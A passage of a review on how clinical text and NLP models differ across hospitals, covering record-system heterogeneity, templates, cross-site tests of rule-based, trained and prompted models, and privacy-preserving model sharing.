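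*Assessing document section heterogeneity across multiple electronic health record systems* (Moon, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared the section headings of 900 passages that mention heart failure, 300 each from the systems IC Chart, Cerner and Epic, at the Mayo Clinic and the nearby Olmsted Medical Center. The passages came under 110 different headings and subheadings. "Assessment and Plan" alone had 23 equivalents, from "A" and "A/P" to "Problem List Items addressed this Visit". Two trained abstractors also had difficulty matching the headings, agreeing on 78% of those with a full equivalent in Centricity, another record system (kappa 0.56), and on 80% of the partial matches (kappa 0.35).

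Moon and colleagues also trained a model on Centricity notes to recognise a section from its sentences. These are its F1 scores:

| Section | Centricity | IC Chart | Cerner | Epic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment and Plan | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| History of Present Illness | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Past Medical History | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Any of the six headings | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

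The model's precision on "Assessment and Plan" fell from 0.94 on Centricity to 0.41 on Cerner, partly because the section was less common there. It held 41% of the Centricity test passages but only 14% of the Cerner ones, where doctors more often mentioned heart failure in a list of problems. Based on the researchers' counts, the lower share alone would have cut precision to about 0.78, so the model was also much worse at telling this section from others on Cerner.

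Moon and colleagues take the bottom row as a sign that the heart failure program would work well in other hospital systems. It would, because its headings hardly matter for heart failure. About nine in ten mentions in the three other systems stood under one of the six headings, and a rule that accepted every mention would have had an F1 of at least 0.94 in each. The researchers don't expect the same for pain, which patients mention everywhere.

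They report results by record system, not by type of hospital, and they say the differences may come from the practices using the systems as much as from the software. A prompted model would probably recognise "A/P" without help. It would have more trouble with headings that combine several sections, such as "Past Medical/Family/Social/Surgical History", which don't show whether an illness is the patient's or a relative's.

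### Templates at an academic centre and two community providers

Only a few comparisons include both academic and community hospitals. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* (Fu, Vassilaki and colleagues, 2022) examined notes on how well older people manage daily tasks such as dressing and bathing. The 673 patients were all in a Mayo Clinic study of ageing, and their notes came from an academic medical centre, a network of community-based health systems and a community hospital.

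The academic centre's records had about 4.5 statements per patient about daily tasks, the community network's had 17.8 and the community hospital's had 1.5. The academic centre and the community network relied heavily on templates and questionnaires. The community hospital used almost none, and its clinicians described patients in their own words. The two community providers differed more from each other than either did from the academic centre, so testing a model at one would have shown little about how it would perform at the other.

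Different templates can be misread in different ways. Therapists in the community network used a form with lines such as "Bed Mobility Goal: Moderate assistance", which gives a target for the patient but could be carelessly recorded as the patient's present ability. The academic centre's newer notes contained questionnaires, with a question in one sentence ("Do you have difficulty dressing or bathing?") and the answer in the next. Software that decided sentence by sentence whether a problem was present got these wrong. Some notes contradicted themselves, with a "yes" to that question followed by "Dressing: Independent", possibly because patients had filled in one part and staff the other.

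The researchers also interviewed seven clinicians at the academic centre about who records this information. Physical and occupational therapists contribute most, followed by nurses, whose screening results go into a separate table outside the notes. Doctors add only brief comments, so a model that read their notes alone would miss much of the information. The researchers did not interview staff at the community sites, where the work may be divided differently.

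### When one hospital changes its record system

All three institutions moved to Epic in 2017 or 2018, and before that each used different software. A gap between the academic centre and a community site might therefore come from the type of hospital or the vendor, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

Miller, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Variation of Clinical Notes induced by EHR Migration*, came closer to isolating the effect of the software. They studied two groups of physicians, in four specialties, at two Mayo Clinic sites that changed record systems, and measured how similar the notes were in meaning and sentence structure before and after the change. The notes differed significantly between the old and new systems and between specialties, but only slightly between the two sites. Both sites belonged to one organisation, so two unrelated hospitals might well differ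 more.

When a hospital replaces its record system, it becomes something like a new hospital for a model. The doctors and many of the patients are the same, but the notes have changed, so the model's accuracy needs to be checked again. Notes may also differ between hospitals that buy from the same vendor. The US Department of Veterans Affairs had about 130 separate versions of its own record system when it began to replace them with a single commercial one. According to *Software is Policy*, an interview study with 29 members of the councils that planned the change, a central aim was to make clinical practice and documentation more uniform across the department's facilities, which took more than installing the software.

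### Patients and missing data at cancer clinics

Differences in case mix can favour either type of hospital. Zeng, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards enhancing the representativeness of patient-reported outcomes collection at community cancer centers*, compared 31,164 patients at two academic and three community radiation oncology clinics from 2020 to 2024. All five belong to Mass General Brigham, a large health system based in Boston, and all gave their patients the same health questionnaire. These are the figures for 2024:

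| | Academic clinics | Community clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 67 | 69 |
| Breast cancer | 19% | 34% |
| Prostate cancer | 23% | 29% |
| Lung cancer | 11% | 10% |
| Other cancers | 47% | 27% |
| Education unknown or declined | 8% | 24% |
| Employment unknown or declined | 4% | 14% |
| Race or ethnicity unknown or declined | 6% | 14% |
| Completed the questionnaire at least once that year | 61% | 59% |

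A model that abstracts records of the three common cancers with 96% accuracy and those of all other cancers with 88% would score 92.2% at the academic clinics and 93.8% at the community ones. Accuracy measured at an academic hospital can therefore also underestimate accuracy at a community one. However, because nearly half the patients in an academic test set have cancers other than the three common ones, it gives a buyer more evidence of how the model handles rare cancers.

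Missing data are a clearer problem for the community clinics. Education level was missing for a quarter of their patients, even though both settings shared a health system and questionnaire programme. These patients include some who declined to answer and some who weren't asked, so the cause is uncertain. Community patients also had fewer recorded illnesses besides cancer (4% had a comorbidity score of 2 or more, against 7%). They may have been healthier, or their records may have been less complete, and a model using the same records couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

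Such differences can shrink. The gap in questionnaire responses narrowed from seven percentage points in 2020, when the rate was 38% at the community clinics against 45%, to two by 2024. Zeng and colleagues credit better software, reminders and a smoother fit with clinic routines. The data were all structured fields, not notes, and came from one specialty in one health system.

### What departments require in their reports

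In pathology, a department's own rules seem to affect how complete its reports are more than its type of hospital does. *Adequacy of surgical pathology reporting of cancer* (2010), a study by the College of American Pathologists, covered 2,125 cancer reports from 86 institutions. Where pathologists routinely used checklists, 88% of reports contained every required item, compared with 34% elsewhere. Across all types of tumour, pathologists commonly left out the extent of invasion, which registrars need to stage a tumour, and whether the edges of the specimen were free of cancer.

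Those figures compare departments with and without checklists, not academic and community hospitals. Pathologists at a centre that gives second opinions did look at academic status. From 2015 to 2019 they checked 558 outside cancer reports against the College's checklists and found 42 complete (7.5%). Of the 143 from academic centres, 11 were complete (7.7%). For breast cancer, 123 of the centre's own 172 reports were complete, against 17 of 249 from outside. The size of that gap is doubtful, because patients who seek a second opinion may have worse reports than most and the centre was judging its own work alongside other people's. Those problems are less likely to explain why academic and other outside hospitals had nearly the same rate.

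Reporting also changes over time. Cancer Care Ontario's *Synoptic Pathology Reporting* grades the province's hospitals on six levels, from a single block of prose to fully coded items. The share of hospitals on the two narrative levels fell from 45% in an early count to 5% in the next. Most of the rest had reached only the third level, where a report looks like a list but its items aren't stored as separate data. The counts combine all Ontario hospitals, so they don't show whether community hospitals changed later than academic ones. They suggest why older collections, such as The Cancer Genome Atlas, can be a poor match for current reports.

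Staff don't always fill in the templates they are given. *Adherence to Evidence‐Based Guidelines and Implications When Designing Electronic Documentation* compared records of urinary catheters at a hospital with an electronic template and one without. Staff recorded the insertion date for 54% of patients with the template and 35% without it, and the name of the person who inserted the catheter for 44% and 12%. They recorded the type of catheter less often with the template (27%) than without it (33%). The study didn't compare types of hospital, and because it covered only two hospitals, other differences between them could have contributed to the results.

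### Radiology reports at two academic hospitals

Radiologists at similar hospitals can write very different reports. *Assessment of the impact of EHR heterogeneity for clinical research* (Fu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) compared 500 brain-scan reports from the Mayo Clinic with 500 from Tufts Medical Center in Boston, both academic hospitals. Tufts radiologists used templates and averaged 368 words or other tokens per report, while Mayo radiologists followed no set form and averaged 217. "No acute territorial infarct" was a stock phrase at Tufts and never appeared in the Mayo reports. When reporting damage to the brain's white matter, Mayo radiologists tended to write "mild leukoaraiosis", while Tufts radiologists noted scattered spots that they called "non-specific" but probably due to small-vessel disease.

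The overall cosine similarity of the two sets was 0.82, the same as for single words at the two Australian hospitals. The kinds of document differ too much for the match to mean much, but on this measure two academic hospitals were no more alike than a city referral hospital and a rural one.

Differences in what radiologists leave out matter more to anyone abstracting these reports. Radiologists gave no severity grade for 20% of patients with white matter disease at Tufts and 9% at Mayo, even though the Tufts reports were longer and more standardised. Tufts reports also mentioned silent strokes, which cause no symptoms, less often. On CT scans of people aged 50 and over, the rate was 7.4%, against 12.5% at Mayo. The patients may have differed, since Mayo draws more people from far away, but interviews after the study also suggested that Tufts radiologists had long thought these findings unimportant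 and often left them out. A model that read every Tufts report correctly could therefore still undercount silent strokes.

### Length, authors and outside documents

Doctors also differ in how much they write about a diagnosis. Frings, Rust and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosis decoded*, examined the diagnosis section of 436 discharge summaries from 112 German hospitals and clinics, some with fewer than 250 beds and some with more than 800. Of these sections, 52% only named the diagnoses, and 43% gave a severity, stage or similar grade. German law requires a discharge diagnosis but doesn't specify its form. The percentages combine hospitals of all sizes, so they don't show whether smaller hospitals gave less detail. A short entry may also be complete for a simple case.

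*Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports* covers 1,412 notes on procedures in the arteries of the heart, from hospitals affiliated with Yale. Notes from the main teaching hospital in New Haven were longer than those from two smaller sister hospitals. The share of complex procedures was almost the same across the hospitals, between 21.5% and 22.2%, so more complicated patients don't seem to explain the longer notes, at least by that definition of complexity.

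A likelier reason is who writes the notes. In academic hospitals, doctors in training (residents, in the United States) write much of the daily record. At two teaching hospitals of the University of Washington, the bylaws require a daily progress note, and residents and senior hospital doctors write most of these notes on a common template that pulls in drug lists and test results (*Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*). Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, measured the notes each group wrote in the intensive care unit of an academic hospital in Portland, Oregon. The median resident's note had 10,690 characters, half of them copied from elsewhere in the record. The median note by an attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, had 1,922 characters, 17% of them copied.

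Copying can leave a note out of date. When the researchers checked the copied text in 173 residents' notes against orders, test results and scans, they found errors in 149 of the notes. Most of the 521 errors were omissions, such as a current antibiotic missing from the plan, and 58 described a situation that had since changed. A community hospital without residents will have few notes of this kind, so its records may be shorter and less repetitive. This is a guess, because neither the Portland nor the Washington researchers included a community hospital.

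Documents from other providers further blur the distinction between academic and community records. Referred patients often arrive with faxed records, and software has to convert the page images to text before a model can read them. Part of an academic hospital's record is therefore community documentation in its least legible form. A test that uses only the hospital's own typed notes leaves these pages out. None of these research groups counted scanned documents by type of hospital, so their work doesn't show how much of the record such a test would miss.

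## Models built at one hospital and tested at another

Differences between two hospitals' records matter to a buyer only if they make a model less accurate. The direct way to check is to build a model at one hospital and test it at another, as researchers did with the self-harm model that scored lower in Gippsland than in Melbourne. Most of these tests date from before 2025 and used hand-written rules or trained models much smaller than today's prompted ones. Their scores are out of date, but the researchers recorded in detail what went wrong and what it took to fix it. Tools that extract or classify what a note contains lost between zero and about eight points at the second hospital, and in the one study that measured the effect of local changes, those changes recovered the loss. Nearly all the test hospitals were academic.

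### Hand-written rules

A rule-based system searches notes for words and patterns that people have listed, with no training step. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic wrote rules for surgeons' notes on hip replacements to extract the surgical approach (the direction from which the surgeon reaches the joint), fixation (whether cement holds the implant in place) and bearing surface (the materials that rub together in the new joint). Han, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Multicenter Validation of Natural Language Processing Algorithms*, applied these rules at Michigan Medicine and the University of Iowa.

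The rules correctly identified the approach in 99.2% of operations at Mayo and 96.6% at Michigan, and the fixation in 90.7% at Mayo and 95.7% at Michigan. They ran unchanged at Michigan, where the reference standard was a joint-replacement registry.

The rise is less impressive than it seems because the rules label an operation "uncemented" whenever its note doesn't mention cement, and 226 of the 256 operations in Michigan's test set were uncemented. A program that always gave that label would have scored 88%. The other 30 operations were hybrids, in which the surgeon cements the stem but not the socket, and the rules labelled 23 of them (77%) correctly.

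The Mayo rules got the surgical approach wrong in 17 of 507 operations, and in 16 of those they found no approach in the note. Michigan surgeons used phrases that were not on Mayo's lists, such as "APPROACH: Posterior", and one typed "shortrotators" as a single word. The rules also discarded the phrase "posterior THA precautions" (THA is total hip arthroplasty, a hip replacement) because they treated "precautions" as a sign of doubt, but at Michigan the phrase meant that the surgeon had gone in from behind.

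Other errors could have happened at any hospital. One patient was offered a choice of approaches and picked the anterior one, but the rules recorded "posterior" because both words were in the note. Han and colleagues could not test extraction of the bearing surface at Michigan, because the registry there gets it from the implants' catalogue numbers, not the notes.

Simple rules also transferred fairly well in a more recent test. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues, 2025) describes tools built at New York University (NYU) to grade how well doctors in training explain their thinking in admission notes. Grading a note is a different task from abstracting information from it, but the tools have to handle the same differences in writing. One tool uses a small trained model to mark the diagnoses in a note and any words that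 rank them, then applies fixed rules. A note with fewer than two diagnoses gets a 0, one with at least two and an explicit ranking gets a 2, and any other note gets a 1. F1 for the three grades was 0.83, 0.78 and 0.75 at NYU, and 0.75, 0.71 and 0.76 at the University of Cincinnati with no further training.

The tools read only the part of a note that discusses the main problem. Doctors at the two hospitals laid out their notes differently, so the Cincinnati researchers had to make one change first, replacing the method for extracting that part with their own.

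### Algorithms shared across a network

Since 2007, the eMERGE network, a group of American health systems that combine medical records with genetic data, has shared rules for finding patients with particular diseases. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* (Pacheco, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-year pilot in which the network added text processing to six of its existing algorithms, including ones for lupus, eczema and inherited high cholesterol. A lead site built each new version and checked it against patients' charts. At least one other site then checked it against its own charts, and the sites adjusted it together until they were satisfied.

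The published scores compare each algorithm with and without text processing, so they don't measure how much accuracy the algorithms lost when they moved to a second site. For example, text processing raised recall for lupus from 79% to 91% and lowered precision from 99% to 96%. The second sites also reviewed a median of only 65 charts, and a precision of 90% measured on that many charts has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

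Text processing raised the recall of an algorithm that finds patients with both asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from 38% to 54% overall. But the algorithm did worse at the second site, run by Kaiser Permanente Washington and the University of Washington, than at the Harvard hospitals where the lead team had built it. Pacheco and colleagues suspect the cause is the way its machine-learning part used counts of features, which depend on how much staff write as well as on how ill the patient is. If doctors at one hospital copy yesterday's note into today's, a word such as "wheezing" can appear ten times for a single episode.

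Sharing algorithms still saved a great deal of work. Developing and checking an algorithm took six months or more, but other sites needed only weeks to install it. The algorithm for heart tracings took 11 months to build and one to three weeks to install. Sites spent some of the installation time finding the right notes, because hospitals sort and name their documents differently.

### Trained models used without changes

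Chow and colleagues built their Taiwanese system at one hospital and then tested it on The Cancer Genome Atlas. Another team trained a separate model for each letter of the TNM stage on Atlas pathology reports, with 4,608 to 6,887 labelled patients per letter. They then ran the models unchanged on reports written at Columbia University Irving Medical Center between 2010 and 2019, using the hospital's tumour registry as the reference standard.

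The models did as well at Columbia as on Atlas reports they had not seen. Average AUC ranged from 0.750 to 0.945 on the Atlas, depending on the letter, and from 0.815 to 0.942 at Columbia. The variety of the Atlas reports probably helped, because a model could not do well by learning one hospital's template.

Report length also affected performance. Two-thirds of the Atlas reports were longer than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Columbia's were longer still on average. An older type of model that reads only the first 512 tokens had an AUC of 0.779 for lymph nodes at Columbia, compared with 0.912 for a model that reads 2,048. The older type would do especially badly at a hospital whose pathologists put the diagnosis at the end of long reports.

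Of the three TNM categories, distant metastasis (M) scored lowest in both datasets, though it scored higher at Columbia than on the Atlas. The labels may be the reason. The team checked ten Atlas reports by hand, and two of the five labelled as having distant metastasis did not meet the definition. Distant metastasis was also rarer in the Atlas, at 6.7% of labelled patients against 20.1% at Columbia.

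The result is less reassuring for a registry for two reasons. AUC measures only ranking, but a registry needs a code for each patient, which depends on the cut-off. The team also left out Columbia's "outside consultation" reports, so the test probably included few patients whose diagnosis had begun at another hospital.

*Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* (Kehl, Jee and colleagues, 2024) describes models that read scan reports and oncologists' notes to determine whether a patient has cancer and whether it is growing or shrinking. The team built the models at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, where trained staff had labelled about 37,000 scan reports and 39,000 notes. They then sent the models for testing to Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York that had about 24,000 labelled reports and 41,000 labelled notes.

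AUC was above 0.90 for every outcome at both hospitals, but F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve varied more. On those two measures, the model for oncologists' notes transferred somewhat less well to New York than the model for scan reports at recognising growing or shrinking tumours. Both hospitals had labelled their records under the same scheme, so the test does not measure any loss from differing definitions.

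### Sharing a model without exposing patients

Dana-Farber could not simply send New York the models it had trained on its own records, because a neural network can memorise parts of its training data, including names and identity numbers, sometimes from a single example. Anyone with the model might then recover that information.

A milder form of leak can come from a membership inference attack, in which an outsider tries to work out whether a particular document was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, confirming that a patient's note was in the training data would reveal the diagnosis. Kehl and colleagues attacked a version of their own model that they had let overfit, and distinguished training notes from other notes with an AUC of 0.71.

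Their remedy has four steps:

1. They train a "teacher" model on Dana-Farber's private, labelled records.
2. The teacher labels documents from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records with patients' identities removed, which researchers can obtain.
3. They train a "student" model on the MIMIC documents alone, to give the same answers as the teacher.
4. They send the student to the other hospital and keep the teacher at home.

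The student model is trained without any private records. At Dana-Farber, its F1 on scan reports was close to the teacher's, so this restriction reduced accuracy only slightly there.

The privacy test of the student was weak, however. The attack on it had an AUC of 0.55, which is consistent with guessing, but the student trained from the overfitted teacher had failed to learn the task and gave nearly the same output for every document, so its answers contained nothing to attack. The privacy case for the method therefore rests on its design, in which the student learns from the private records only through the teacher's scores on public text.

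The method also needs public documents that resemble the private ones. MIMIC has scan reports much like Dana-Farber's, but the team had to use discharge summaries in place of oncologists' notes. That may be why the student model for notes did less well in New York, although Kehl and colleagues point out that scan reports also vary less between hospitals. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

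They also tried to avoid private labels by using Llama 3, a general-purpose model from 2024, as the teacher. On Dana-Farber's oncologist notes, the student's AUC for whether the patient had any cancer was 0.48, no better than chance. Its AUC was 0.86 for growing tumours and 0.83 for shrinking ones. Models have improved so much since then that these results are poor evidence about current models.

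Other ways around the problem also have drawbacks. In federated learning, each hospital keeps its records and shares only the changes that training makes to the model's parameters. Because those changes come from private records, a hospital's lawyers may object to sharing them too. The cancer-stage model avoided this problem because its developers trained it on public reports, but few kinds of clinical document have a public collection as varied as the Atlas. Rules contain no patient records, but the hip-replacement rules still needed security clearance, which took days to months depending on the hospital.

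Contracts can also limit which models a second hospital can test. NYU's best tool for grading notes was a language model trained on 7.25 million of its own clinical notes. Cincinnati had to use an open model called GatorTron instead because the two universities had not finished their data-sharing agreement.

### How much local adjustment recovers

At Michigan, the researchers revised the hip-replacement rules using 80% of the patients and kept the other 20% for testing. They worked through the errors with a registry professional, added the missing phrases and gave priority to the sections of a note that describe the operation. Accuracy for the surgical approach rose from 96.6% to 99.0%, almost exactly the same as at Mayo, and errors fell from 17 to 4. Accuracy for fixation rose from 95.7% to 98.0%, with 26 of the 30 hybrid cases correct instead of 23.

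The Iowa team had no registry, so a nurse read 100 notes to create the reference standard. The team used 50 of them to revise the rules, which then scored 100% for approach, 98% for fixation and 92% for bearing surface on the other 50. The fixation score is almost meaningless, since 49 of the 50 operations were uncemented and the rules got the remaining one wrong. One revision changed the default answer for bearing surface to suit the mix of implants at Iowa, which improves the score there but could lower it at other hospitals.

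Han and colleagues had the same worry about Michigan's changes and did not know whether the revised rules would still work at Mayo. They suggest that experts from all the sites decide which changes go into the shared version and which stay local. Otherwise, each hospital ends up with its own version, and a score from one can't be used to predict performance at the others.

The usual way to adapt a trained model to a new hospital is fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on that hospital's records. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning across four hospitals in one New York health system. Their model uses a doctor's admission note to predict whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge.

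The researchers fine-tuned one shared model on all four hospitals' notes, and then made a separate version for each hospital from its notes alone. They tested both on new patients from the second half of 2021:

| Hospital | Notes used for fine-tuning | AUC, shared model | AUC, local version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 |
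| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 |

The shared model was trained on notes from every hospital, so this was not a test at an unfamiliar one, but it shows how unevenly a model can perform within a single system. The model performed worst at the two hospitals with few notes, and local versions helped most there, though Hospital 4's was still not much better than guessing.

Hospital 4's low score has more than one possible cause. The shared model's AUC there was 0.709 on a random sample of notes from the same years as the training data, and it fell sharply only on new patients from later months. The test group may also have been small. If Hospital 4 supplied the same share of the test notes as of the training notes, it had about 440 test notes, with about 60 readmissions, and a six-point gain could be due to chance.

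Local versions improved the predicted probabilities more. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted risk and patients' actual return rate, fell from 0.27 to 0.08 at Hospital 3 and from 0.42 to 0.22 at Hospital 4.

The researchers also added similar notes from the large hospitals to the training data for the two small ones, but this slightly lowered the AUC on later patients at both. The number of notes did not fully explain the differences between hospitals, since Hospital 1's model still outperformed Hospital 2's when both trained on equal numbers. Case mix could be part of the reason, as AUC across the system was 0.81 for patients aged 18 to 35 and 0.65 for those over 60.

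At the two large hospitals, accuracy improved most as the number of training notes increased from 100 to 1,000. A small hospital could collect that many, and for readmission it would already have the labels, because its own system records which patients came back. For abstraction, a registrar would have to label each record by hand.

Cincinnati's experience suggests how hard it can be to fine-tune a model on local notes. The team had 450 graded notes and limited computing equipment. To grade the diagnoses, they fine-tuned GatorTron on their own notes, but it did worse than the counting rules they had imported from NYU, so they adopted the rules. For grading how well a doctor explained the reasoning, GatorTron had an AUC of 0.81 at NYU and 0.72 at Cincinnati. The interval around the Cincinnati figure ran from 0.51 to 0.93, too wide to show whether the model performed worse there. A community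 hospital without a data science department would probably find fine-tuning even harder.

### Style or content

A model that writes prose can score lower at a new hospital because it gets facts wrong or because it writes in the old hospital's style, and the two causes are easy to confuse. In *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild*, Pradeepkumar, Chen and Sun (2026) tried to separate them using a model that writes reports directly from EEGs, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They trained one version at Brigham and Women's Hospital and another at Massachusetts General Hospital, both large teaching hospitals in Boston, and tested both on reports from Massachusetts General.

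The imported version scored 0.36 for word overlap with the real reports, against 0.56 for the version trained locally. Its BERTScore, which compares meaning, was only about 8% lower, at 0.80 against 0.87. Massachusetts General's reports have several sections, while Brigham's mostly consist of one long description, so the imported version had not been trained on the layout it had to match. Pradeepkumar and colleagues conclude that it kept much of the reports' content but missed the local conventions.

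The study's own baselines cast doubt on this. A general-purpose language model given the patient's history but no EEG also had a BERTScore of 0.80 on the Massachusetts General reports. EEG reports share so much vocabulary that a plausible invented one gets a high score. Compared with that baseline, the model trained elsewhere had lost nearly all the advantage that the locally trained model gained from the recordings. Its word overlap was a little better than the baseline's, at 0.36 against 0.30.

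Checking the facts in the model's reports would give better evidence. The researchers had six experts rate reports for clinical correctness, and inspected others by hand to see whether the model had recognised an abnormal recording and named the correct side of the brain. But they give only automatic scores for the model at Massachusetts General. At Brigham, where the model was built, its BERTScore fell from 0.88 to 0.54 when they gave it another patient's recording, so its reports there do depend on the EEG. Repeating this test at Massachusetts General would have shown whether the same was true there.

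Abstraction mostly avoids this problem because the output is a code, such as 4 for Summary Stage, which is right or wrong regardless of the style of the report the model read.

### Which hospitals took part

These are the changes in score when each extraction or grading tool moved, in points out of 100:

| Tool and measure | Test hospital | Change on moving | Difference from home after local adjustment |
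|---|---|---|---|
| Hip-replacement rules, approach (accuracy) | Michigan Medicine | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| Hip-replacement rules, fixation (accuracy) | Michigan Medicine | +5.0 | +7.3 |
| Cancer-stage models (AUC) | Columbia | No overall loss | Not tried |
| Cancer-outcome models (AUC) | Memorial Sloan Kettering | Above 90 at both | Not tried |
| Rules for grading diagnoses (F1, three grades) | Cincinnati | −8, −7, +1 | Not tried |

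The rows use different measures, so they can't be averaged. The evidence that local work recovers lost performance comes from one set of rules at one hospital, where the initial loss was under three points.

Every test hospital in the table is academic, and so is Massachusetts General. The losses therefore apply to tools that moved between large, research-oriented institutions with similar staff and patients. The eMERGE network is a partial exception because its test sites included Kaiser Permanente Washington, Geisinger and the Marshfield Clinic, which provide a great deal of everyday care. But they also do research, and the network did not report scores by type of hospital. Rahman and colleagues kept their four hospitals anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether the two small ones were community hospitals.

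The largest body of community records belongs to Flatiron Health, a New York company that assembles cancer patients' records for research. *Approach to machine learning for extraction of real-world data variables* (Adamson, Waskom and colleagues, 2023) describes its extraction models, which draw on records from about 280 US cancer practices with some 800 sites. Most US cancer patients are treated in community clinics, and the database largely reflects that. Flatiron's abstractors had labelled the records of more than 300,000 patients by hand, and the company trained its models to reproduce their labels for facts such as stage, tumour type, smoking history and surgery.

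This training set is close to ideal for a model that has to work in both settings, but the published results don't show whether the models do. Adamson and colleagues report only that their model recognises non-squamous lung cancer with 96% recall and 94% precision. They say they omit other scores because a score applies only to patients like those in the test set. They don't report separate scores for academic and community practices, although they write that their test sets are large enough to score subgroups separately. They describe setting aside data for testing but don't mention setting aside whole practices, so even a separate score for community practices might come from clinics whose records helped train the models. The models could do worse at a clinic that contributed no records.

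## General-purpose models prompted at several hospitals

Flatiron's models depended on a huge number of labelled records, which a hospital doesn't need if it prompts a model instead. Many researchers also expect prompted models to lose less accuracy than trained ones when used at a new hospital.

It is reasonable to expect general-purpose models to work well across hospitals. They have had no chance to learn one hospital's templates as shortcuts, and they were trained on so much text that they have probably seen most of the ways doctors write "metastatic". If a definition changes, somebody can edit the prompt instead of relabelling thousands of records. But the prompt can still be tailored to one hospital, and it can't supply facts missing from the notes.

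A proper test of the claim would run one model with the same prompt at several hospitals and score the results for each hospital separately, against reference answers that people had prepared in the same way everywhere. The closest studies each lack at least one of these features.

### From a Boston children's hospital to Indiana

*Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text* (2025) describes a prompt that was transferred between hospitals unchanged. The task was to find 11 symptoms of respiratory infection, such as cough, fever and loss of taste or smell, in emergency department notes. This is harder than searching for words, because a note can mention a symptom that the patient doesn't have, as in the instruction "Use albuterol inhaler as needed for difficulty breathing".

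Three experts at Boston Children's Hospital, an academic hospital, wrote guidelines for human reviewers on what counted as each symptom. The team turned these into five prompts. The shortest only told the model to act as a chart reviewer, and the longest contained the full guidelines, with synonyms and exclusions. They tried every prompt with four ways of handling the output on 103 Boston notes, then ran the best combination for each of four models on 202 more. GPT-4 did best, with an F1 of 91.4%.

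They then ran GPT-4 with the same prompt on 308 notes from 21 emergency departments in Indiana's statewide health information exchange, a network through which hospitals share records. GPT-4's F1 on these notes was 94.0%. Pairs of experts had labelled the notes from their own site and agreed almost perfectly, with an average kappa of 0.96.

The researchers also looked for the symptoms in the diagnosis codes that staff enter when a patient leaves, which gave an F1 of 45.1% in Boston and 26.9% in Indiana. Staff evidently recorded symptoms much less consistently in codes than in notes, so a method that reads notes had an advantage regardless of the quality of its model.

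The 2.6-point rise in F1 suggests that GPT-4 did no worse on Indiana's notes than on Boston's, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 did better. F1 depends on how common each symptom is in the test notes, which may have differed because Boston's patients were 21 or younger and Indiana's were of any age.

The way the team chose the notes may have helped. They used cTAKES, an older program that finds medical terms in text, to pick out notes with symptoms, so that even rare symptoms would appear often enough to score. Notes that described symptoms in wording cTAKES didn't recognise were less likely to be in the test, and unusual local wording might cause a model to make mistakes at a new hospital. The task was also fairly easy to transfer between hospitals. Every patient had a COVID-19 diagnosis from the first two years or so of the pandemic, when emergency staff everywhere were probably asking about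 the same symptoms. The answer, unlike many cancer stages, was also in a single note.

The best prompt also depended on the model. GPT-4 did best with a prompt that listed what to include for each symptom, and Mixtral, an open model, did best with one that listed what to exclude. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did best with the shortest prompt. A hospital that uses the Boston prompt with a different model therefore can't rely on the published score.

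### Fine-tuned models are a different case

Some of the evidence that large language models generalise well across hospitals comes from models fine-tuned on labelled notes, so it is weak evidence about prompted models. In *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024) compared LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta, with BERT, an older and much smaller type of language model. They fine-tuned both on 1,413 notes, of which 1,292 came from UT Physicians, a university-linked practice in Houston, and 96 from MTSamples, a public collection of sample reports. The other 25 came from MIMIC-III, a research dataset from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, an academic hospital in Boston. They also tested the models on 50 notes from i2b2, a research dataset not used in training.

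The models had two jobs. They had to mark every problem, test, drug and other treatment in a note, and then link each one to its details, such as a dose, a date or the word "no". These are the F1 scores for exact matches:

| Job and model | UT Physicians | MTSamples | MIMIC-III | i2b2 (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking items, LLaMA 3 70B | 0.932 | 0.876 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Marking items, BERT | 0.921 | 0.833 | 0.810 | 0.798 |
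| Linking details, LLaMA 3 70B | 0.937 | 0.795 | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| Linking details, BERT | 0.898 | 0.670 | 0.808 | 0.703 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that LLaMA generalises better than BERT. Their results support this for marking items, where LLaMA's score fell by 6 points between UT Physicians and i2b2 and BERT's fell by 12. For linking details to those items, both scores fell by about 19 points, so LLaMA kept the 4-point lead it had at UT Physicians. Abstraction needs those links, since a model that finds "metastasis" but misses the "no" in front of it will enter the wrong stage.

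The i2b2 notes were also partly familiar, since some came from Beth Israel Deaconess, which had supplied the 25 MIMIC-III notes, and the rest came from Partners HealthCare, another Boston health system. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a LLaMA model and BERT on those 25 notes alone. LLaMA was then 10 points better than BERT at marking items in the Houston notes (0.761 against 0.661) but only 1 point better on i2b2 (0.793 against 0.783). The larger model's advantage therefore depended heavily on how much the notes differed from its training notes.

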